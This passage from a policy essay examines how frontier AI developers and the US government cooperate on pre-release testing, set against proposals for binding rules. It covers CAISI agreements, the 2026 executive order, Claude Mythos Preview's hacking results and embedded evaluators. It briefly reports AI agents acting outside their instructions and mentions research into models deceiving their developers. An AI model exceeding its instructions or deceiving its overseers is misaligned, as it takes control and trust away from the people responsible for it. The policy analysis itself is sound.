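# Voluntary and mandatory cooperation between frontier AI companies and governments, and the case for written rules on model release

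## How AI companies and the US government cooperate before a model is released

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time its developer builds it. As AI improves, a model that counted as frontier in 2024 may be ordinary now. Only a few companies train such models. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Most of them let federal officials examine new models before customers get access, though no federal law requires this. The cooperation is based on agreements between the companies and a small office in the Commerce Department, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, and a testing framework that the White House finished that August. The White House showed the framework to companies but did not publish it.

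People in the field call the examination pre-deployment testing. It exists because a developer who makes a model better at programming or chemistry in general does not know in advance which dangerous things the model will then be able to do. Someone has to try it and see. Government testers look for dangerous abilities and for weak safeguards, meaning the refusals and filters that a company adds to prevent misuse. The abilities that worry them are mostly matters of national security. In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up an interagency group for the work, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its remit, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, covers nuclear and radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. (NIST is the National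 Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's measurement and standards agency.)

Debate about these arrangements tends to merge three separate questions: whether the rule is written down or a company and some officials settle each case as it comes; whether competitors, journalists and members of Congress can read it; and whether a public authority can punish a breach or order a company to comply. A confidential contract, for example, is written and enforceable but not public. Courts usually won't hold a company to a pledge in a press release, even though the pledge is written and public. Two people who both ask for "clear rules" on model release may therefore want different things, one of them publication and the other penalties.

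### Claude Mythos Preview and the turn to cyber risk

Cybersecurity was one of many concerns until 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. Under the name Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers so that they could start repairing important software before models with similar abilities became widely available. Anthropic made this decision itself, and no federal rule required it.

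A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, an exploit is working code that uses it, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that nobody had found before. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user directed it to. One of the flaws it found, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening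 and had a complete one by morning.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack, which matters more for policy than the model's scores. The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which every frontier company is pursuing. Officials therefore had good reason to expect similar hacking ability in other companies' next models, whether or not those companies intended it.

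Developers have an interest in their models looking powerful, so outside checks are valuable. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeds 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

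Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pooled about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities rose steeply after April, but Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that wide availability would probably force defenders to patch much faster or face many more successful attacks.

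On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered Wall Street leaders at the Treasury to make sure they were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). An essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) quotes a remark that "No one cared about AI until Mythos" and calls it fundamentally true. That slightly overstates the change, since the Commerce Department had by then been signing testing agreements for more than a year and a half. But Mythos Preview drew the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber director into work that had belonged mainly to a standards agency.

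### The CAISI agreements

The Commerce Department's testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and is small for the work it does. It began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under the new name in June 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI were the first companies to sign agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding gives the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest ways to make the models safer. NIST presented the arrangement as building on the voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to the White House in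 2023. The memoranda had about the same legal force as those commitments, since a memorandum of this kind is not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

On 5 May 2026, four weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's directives. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need to know how much the model could do for someone who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards, and a refusal from a fully protected model shows only that the safeguards worked that time. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

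Evaluators from across government may join CAISI's staff in evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The taskforce's first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies took part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

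The public sees little of this cooperation, and it saw even less over the summer of 2026. NIST has published summaries of what the agreements provide. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, in the same month it had announced them. CAISI also used to publish some of its findings. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports while they carried out the new executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Internal testing was to continue.

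At least one senator from the president's party objected to the pause. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a letter of 30 June in which Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again as far as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them.

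CAISI also cannot stop a release. Its findings are advice, and as Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to follow them. If testers found that a model gave real help with a weapon and the company launched it anyway, CAISI could warn other parts of the government and try to persuade the company, but it could not impose a penalty or issue an order. Persuasion depends on people knowing and trusting each other, so turnover in CAISI's leadership makes it harder. The White House removed one CAISI director in April 2026, four days into the job. The next, Chris Fall, stepped down after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

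### Section 3 of the June 2026 executive order

Trump's order was nearly abandoned in May. The White House had invited the leaders of five AI companies to an Oval Office signing ceremony, but a few last-minute phone calls stopped it, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. They add that the order was so deferential to industry that it disclaimed any mandatory authority. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model, but the version Trump signed on 2 June gives it up to 30.

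Much of the order deals with defending government and private computer systems. Section 3, which many accounts have described loosely, covers model release. The official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the NSA (on behalf of the Secretary of War) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a test and a voluntary procedure around it. The Commerce Department, which had run the testing until then, has only a consulting role.

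The agencies must first develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The threshold is based only on cyber ability, so a model that gave dangerous help with pathogens but was poor at hacking would fall outside section 3. Among the federal arrangements described here, only the CAISI agreements would cover it.

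The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would judge. The government would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that this would take some time, but the delay seems small compared with the value of a second opinion on a judgment that outsiders cannot inspect.

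Participation is voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If so, it may give the government access, under conditions that protect confidentiality and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". A company that allowed only two days would still comply with the order. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, points out that the press has therefore been wrong to describe a 30-day review before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may keep their privileged access.

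The government and the developer choose those partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The reasoning is much the same as for Project Glasswing, which is to let defenders patch vulnerabilities before attackers get an equivalent tool. The order contains no criteria for who qualifies. A bank or software company on the list gains both protection and the use of a product that its competitors cannot buy. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that applicants could at least tell whether they were eligible.

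Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Agencies therefore cannot fine a company for ignoring section 3 or use it to delay a launch. The disclaimer does not remove powers that agencies hold under other laws, which section 5 of the order expressly preserves.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

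On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was final but did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) also reports the confirmation without describing the framework's contents. The next day representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, reviewed the document at the White House with the Office of the National Cyber Director. Even after the meeting it was unclear whether the text was fully settled, according to Gao (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington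 is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

Everything known about the contents comes from attendees or people who heard from them, nearly all of whom are anonymous. These accounts deserve less confidence than the text of the order.

By these accounts the framework covers closed models, which customers use through the company's own service, if they show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Nolan's source said that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are exempt, according to three people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption spares developers of open models a review, but some American developers fear that customers will come to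 prefer closed products with implied government approval. It also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington. In August open models were still behind the best closed ones, which is presumably why officials felt able to exempt them. But if an open model does cross the threshold, a review before release would matter more for it than for a closed model, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

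Companies may hand over a covered model for up to 30 days before release. Press accounts don't make clear whether "release" here means release to trusted partners, as in the order, or to the public. Officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch-ready as possible, with good technical reason. Epoch AI compared benchmark results and found that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. A government test of the early version would have missed most of that improvement. The drawback of testing late is that the findings arrive when the company already has a launch date and customers waiting.

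The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log access in detail. The framework reportedly also limits employees' access to the models during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If so, the limit would apply to a company's internal use of a powerful model it has built but not released, which most governance proposals ignore. But the phrase is short and second-hand, and it could as easily refer to government staff.

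No single agency runs the review. Nolan describes an assortment of administration officials, and Gao says National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick lead it jointly. A company that disagreed with a finding might not know whom to contact.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. There is an obvious reason to keep the tests secret, since a hacking test loses much of its value once developers can tune their models to it, and its contents might help attackers. That reasoning does not apply to the procedure, which covers who should submit a model, at what stage, to whom, and what happens afterwards. A small company that was not at the meeting cannot prepare for steps it has never seen. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy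 group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected in a post that Nolan quotes: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

### Where each arrangement stands

The table lists these arrangements alongside the 2023 White House commitments and the accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026. The accord's commitments are only "morally binding", a phrase from the headline of Duball's article, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The last row covers informal cooperation, which means the calls and briefings through which a company and officials settle a particular release.

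| Arrangement | Written? | Public? | Enforceable against a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Yes | In summary | No |
| Executive order, section 3, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | No; it directs agencies only |
| Cyber benchmark and threshold | Yes | No, classified | No |
| Testing framework, August 2026 | Yes | No, shown to companies | No |
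| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, "morally binding" |
| Informal cooperation | No | No | No rule to enforce |

A "no" in the last column means that no authority can punish a company for breaching that particular arrangement, but the company may still not be free to refuse. The government also buys AI services, controls exports and helps choose who gets early access to the strongest models. A company will consider all of that when it weighs an official's request, whether or not anyone has written it down.

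## The case for keeping cooperation voluntary

Most people who want cooperation to stay voluntary accept that the government should see powerful models early, but they object to a law that would make companies wait for permission to release them. The Trump administration has held roughly this position since January 2025, when it rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A Hoover Institution paper describes the administration's approach since then as a "light touch" that puts innovation and American competitiveness first. The June 2026 order kept to that approach by ruling out mandatory licensing. Two writers outside government have worked out the position in more detail. They think testing before release is worthwhile and that officials need no new powers to get it.

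### Two or three weeks to "kick the tires"

Dean Ball is a former White House technology adviser now at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Kevin Frazier directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas. They published their plan, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), on 5 May 2026, the day CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The problem they describe is that a company knows what its new model can do weeks or months before the people who have to defend against it. Small businesses, nonprofits and local election offices are the worst prepared.

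Under the plan, a company with a materially more capable model would give it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release. CAISI would run objective evaluations using methods it had made public. If the results showed that the model would expose critical infrastructure or public bodies to attack, CAISI would immediately tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA's director would then decide whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the Homeland Security Act's condition for using certain extra powers. If so, the director could draw on the existing federal Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public and private organisations find their vulnerabilities and protect their networks.

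The test helps defenders without delaying the company's launch, and it doesn't require the power to stop a release. Ball and Frazier also doubt that existing law would let the president compel testing, so they think only a voluntary scheme is possible unless Congress acts.

The legal trigger looks like the weak point, because it refers to a specific incident that is about to happen, whereas a new model makes many unspecified incidents somewhat more likely. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model like Claude Mythos Preview would probably qualify, since a couple of dozen criminals with such a tool could do widespread economic harm. A cautious government lawyer might disagree. Three weeks is also very little time for a county election office to receive an assessment, let alone fix the problems found.

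Ball and Frazier give two reasons companies would agree to voluntary testing. The first is to avoid embarrassment. They imagine a company releasing a model with strong hacking abilities days before the November elections. Losing candidates could then claim that someone had used it to break into election systems, and officials would find the claim hard to dismiss. If the company had skipped federal testing, it would get much of the blame. The second reason is that a voluntary scheme is the most likely way to prevent a mandatory one. In return, CISA would have to guard what it learned about a model as carefully as it guards vulnerability reports from private researchers, or companies would expect leaks and stay out.

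The proposed length falls between the 14-day window that some industry officials had pushed for in Trump's order, according to the lobbying firm BGR, and the order's maximum of 30 days.

Ball soon lost confidence in how the government was running its voluntary scheme. By 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he was calling it a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. According to a summary by SmarterX, he proposed that government-certified auditors check each company against its own published safety framework, which was very different from the plan of 5 May. He still wanted outside checks, but no longer trusted officials to run them without written requirements.

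### Why the threat of a law matters

Ball and Frazier's second answer has a close parallel in environmental economics. Factories often agreed to cut pollution before any law required them to. Segerson and Miceli's 1997 working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, which led to a journal article in 1998, models such agreements as bargains made under the threat of legislation.

A simple version needs three quantities. A voluntary measure costs the company V. A law on the same subject would cost it M. If the company refuses the measure, Congress passes the law with probability p. Refusal therefore has an expected cost of p times M. If agreeing makes the threat go away, a company that cares only about money agrees when

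V < pM

Suppose a testing scheme would cost a company $30 million in staff time and delayed sales, and a licensing law would cost it $200 million. (The figures are invented.) If refusing the scheme brings a 25% chance of the law, refusal has an expected cost of $50 million, so the company is better off joining. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $20 million, and the company is better off refusing. It is indifferent at 15%, which is the cost of the scheme divided by the cost of the law.

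| Chance of the law (p) | Expected cost of refusing (pM) | Does the company accept a $30 million scheme? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | Yes |
| 25% | $50 million | Yes |
| 15% | $30 million | Indifferent |
| 10% | $20 million | No |
| 5% | $10 million | No |

The middle column also shows the most expensive scheme the company would accept. As p falls, officials can still get an agreement, but only by asking for less. Segerson and Miceli reach the same result more formally. With one company, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, but how much pollution it removes depends on the probability of legislation. If that probability is high enough, the agreement can, but won't necessarily, achieve the best outcome for society.

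A company may have other reasons to agree. If taking part also saves it an expected $15 million in reputational damage, it will accept the $30 million scheme even when p is 10%, because $20 million plus $15 million is more than $30 million. A similar motive probably explains why companies signed testing agreements when a federal licensing law looked unlikely. But this motive only supports measures that are cheap or that improve the company's reputation.

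Having several companies makes agreement harder. Suppose there are five, and each one that joins lowers the chance of the law by five percentage points, from 25% to zero if all five join. Together they would each pay $30 million to avoid an expected $50 million. But a single company's decision to join saves it only 5% of the law's $200 million cost, or $10 million, so each waits for the others and nobody joins. Segerson and Miceli find that free-riding makes an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, are more hopeful. In their model, the government threatens an emissions tax unless the whole industry meets a target, and some companies still find it worthwhile to join while the rest benefit without joining. If the same happened in AI, a few large developers would accept tests to prevent a law, while a competitor avoided both the tests and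 the law.

Companies can also lobby to lower p. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, treats the threat and its probability as products of the political contest, not as fixed. In the example above, suppose $5 million of lobbying would cut the chance of the law from 25% to 10%. The company would then face $25 million in expected costs ($5 million for lobbying and $20 million from the law), which is less than the $30 million scheme, so it lobbies and refuses to join. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, adds that governments may turn to voluntary programmes because opponents have blocked anything stronger. Where that has happened, p is already low, and the government will probably ask for little.

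The model also explains a disagreement among opponents of mandatory rules. Ball and Frazier assume that a voluntary scheme lowers the chance of a mandatory one. David Sacks, the investor who was the White House's AI czar until early 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, expects the reverse. In August 2026 he called one idea for voluntary industry standards a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which brokers in practice have to join. Sacks fears that standards and pre-release tests would begin as self-regulation and become obligations. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, said of the June order that the same general fear remained. If that fear is justified, signing up raises p, and a company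 that wants to avoid regulation should refuse even a scheme that is easy to comply with. Google, however, wants something close to what Sacks fears. According to Gao, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, has proposed an independent body, supported by industry and overseen by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits.

Nobody can observe p, but it seems to have risen during 2026. Lexie White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a draft in September that could require government approval before companies launch certain models. On this account, anyone who wants voluntary cooperation to achieve much should want Congress to look ready to act. People who praise voluntary cooperation but campaign against every federal bill weaken companies'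 main financial reason to cooperate.

### Immature tests

Nobody can yet test whether a model is dangerous as reliably as engineers can crash-test a car. A law that names a test may therefore force companies to keep passing it after researchers have found it uninformative. A May essay in Fortune (2026) goes further and criticises the premise that anyone can determine risk from capabilities and pre-release tests, without watching how a system behaves in use. It traces that premise to consumer-product regulation and cites the European Union's AI Act, under which the developer of a "high-risk" system must show before sale that the system meets requirements for its intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so its developer has much less to test against.

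Recent history supports the worry that legislation would lag behind AI progress. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level hacking exercises. A year later, Mythos Preview could complete most of them. If Congress had passed a statute in early 2025 defining an exceptional model as one that "completes an expert-level exercise", the definition would have been out of date within about a year. Under a voluntary scheme, testers can drop an outdated exercise the same week.

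However, Congress could require companies to submit models and leave an agency to choose and revise the tests. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals for keeping governments' options open, recommends definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. Just Security argues that hacking ability is a testable criterion, and much less contested than whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon. It considers voluntariness the main flaw of the June order. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Such a law could cover how a company manages risk without specifying which test score is too high. Ball was therefore open to some binding law a year before he proposed the voluntary test period.

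These replies mostly answer the charge of rigidity, but leaving definitions to an agency can cause long delays. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covered (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). An agency that has to consult on, draft and defend each definition may produce flexible rules very late. Because AI changes every few months, the risk of delay is a serious argument for agreements that two parties can amend by email.

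### What companies will show to people they trust

Developers already give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards removed and let it look for embarrassing faults before launch. Defenders of voluntary cooperation think companies do this because the findings cannot easily lead to a fine. They expect that if testers worked for an enforcement agency, the company's lawyers would sit in on every meeting and engineers would answer only the question asked. Ball and Frazier's demand for careful handling of shared information rests on the same expectation.

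A legislature could address part of this concern by forbidding officials to use test findings in enforcement cases, but it would still have trouble making engineers talk freely. The best evidence that companies will voluntarily go well beyond the law comes from the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These "embedded evaluators" examine models as ordinary testers do, but they can also read internal documents, watch training and question staff.

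Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in September. On 18 September the company announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, in which each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. A more thorough arrangement followed in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. It argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that trusted outsiders can read the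 material and report their conclusions.

Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. The company gave up any veto over publication but can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed.

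The first results, which appeared on 5 November, concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because models that help to build their successors could shorten the time available for safety work. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration, with considerable uncertainty, to the use of AI in research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers.

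METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Without METR's access, outsiders would have had only the public wording.

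Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. In a reply of 4 December, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Under this voluntary arrangement the committee had to accept the refusal, whereas bank examiners report to a public authority that can demand the file.

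Gyges (2026) raised a similar objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September before the terms were public. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wishes. METR discloses these ties. Its willingness to contradict Anthropic in November is some evidence that it is not dependent on the company, but no law obliges Anthropic to keep the evaluators on site after a report it dislikes.

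OpenAI's version gives outsiders less. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including their raw chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests to see more. Transluce takes no payment, and it can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

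The most important limit concerns models that OpenAI uses internally but has not released. Transluce will examine at least one such model but may publish nothing about it. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will read them, but the public will hear only about models already on sale. That leaves out the period before release, when a warning would be most useful.

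*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a six-person team from Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, working inside OpenAI for four months. The team has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and takes the view, which seems right, that the pilot is welcome because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it, but that it falls short of what Altman pledged.

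By then, both companies had signed the White House accord, which includes a promise to work with outside evaluators, and the Senate was negotiating a bill that had a real chance of passing. The timing fits the threat-of-law model, but it also fits a simpler explanation. In a series of incidents that summer and autumn, AI agents had acted outside their instructions, which gave both companies a reason to reassure the public.

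### Incumbents and small developers

Regulatory capture is when regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Sacks has accused Anthropic of this for over a year. In October 2025 he said it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was the main cause of state laws that were damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In March 2026 he said the company wanted a "permissioning regime" in which developers go to Washington before they release a model or sell advanced chips abroad. MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site that shares his view, quotes the March remarks and reports that he thought Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors.

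Mandatory approval favors large companies, whatever the motive behind it. Every applicant needs lawyers and security staff, a large expense that is fixed regardless of the company's size. A $5 million review takes less than 1% of revenue from a company that earns billions, but a tenth of the money from a startup that has raised $50 million. Waiting a month for approval also hurts a company with one product more than a company with twenty. And because officials learn what a good safety process looks like from the developers they already know, the requirements may end up resembling what incumbents already do.

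Amodei replied to critics in August, after one of them, Sacks, had accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In posts quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down. A law that applies only to the largest developers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, is at least not an obvious barrier to small ones. The danger is that if a statute defines a large developer by a fixed amount of computing power, cheaper chips will bring smaller companies under the law each year unless the figure keeps rising.

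Voluntary arrangements are also open to capture. Large companies have read the unpublished August framework, and they help choose the trusted partners for their own models. This strongly favors incumbents, even without a licensing statute. Concern about incumbents is therefore a good reason to oppose badly drafted approval powers, but not to prefer private arrangements to published rules.

Developers of open-weight models have the most to lose from approval powers, because they cannot easily promise to monitor or recall what they release. Gao describes Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as a camp that opposes early restrictions on models themselves. They believe open models strengthen competition and cyber defence, and that restricting them would leave the market to a few closed companies. All three are very large, so the dispute over regulation is not simply between large companies and small ones.

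### The race with China

Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in September that it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to think America could limit itself and expect China to do the same, Lexie White reports. Sacks has warned that pessimism about AI could lose America the race, according to Fortune (2026). Guthrie objected to rules that would "handcuff our country", but he did not rule out legislation. His committee was studying a bipartisan bill at the time, including its possible requirements for third-party testing.

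How much a review would set back American companies depends on the size of their lead. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in late 2026 they were some months behind the best closed American models. If the gap is six months and every American frontier model waits three weeks for testing, the lead in released products falls to a little over five months. It stays there because each company keeps training its next model while the government tests the last one. Testing would reduce the lead further only if it delayed the start of the next project, or if officials could extend the wait.

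A three-week delay sets a company back by the same amount whether the company volunteers for it or a statute requires it. A mandatory regime can add uncertainty about when the delay will end. The China argument is therefore strong against an approval power with no deadline but weak against a short, fixed test period. Ball and Frazier's own proposal would be hard to defend if every delay of a few weeks gave China an advantage.

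The White House's exemption for open-weight models spares American open-weight developers a delay that their Chinese competitors would not face, but it puts the whole burden of review on closed American models. Once an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at hacking, anyone can run it with the safeguards removed, and American test periods will not have delayed this. Defenders have only as long as Chinese models lag behind American ones to patch their systems. A shorter lag makes delay more expensive for American companies, and it also makes a few weeks of early access more valuable to defenders.

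China itself has mandatory rules on release. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, companies do so before launch. The assessment deals largely with what a model may say, including about politics, so it is a poor guide to how a test for dangerous abilities would work. The measures also do not cover research or services offered only abroad. Even so, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier while following a mandatory procedure at home, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that any compulsory step before release would make the United States lose its lead.

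## The case that each company's good conduct is not enough

Defenders of voluntary cooperation can fairly cite Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. Their critics can accept that most frontier companies mean well and still argue that the public is exposed. The argument has four premises:

1. Releasing a frontier model can harm people who have no dealings with the company that built it.
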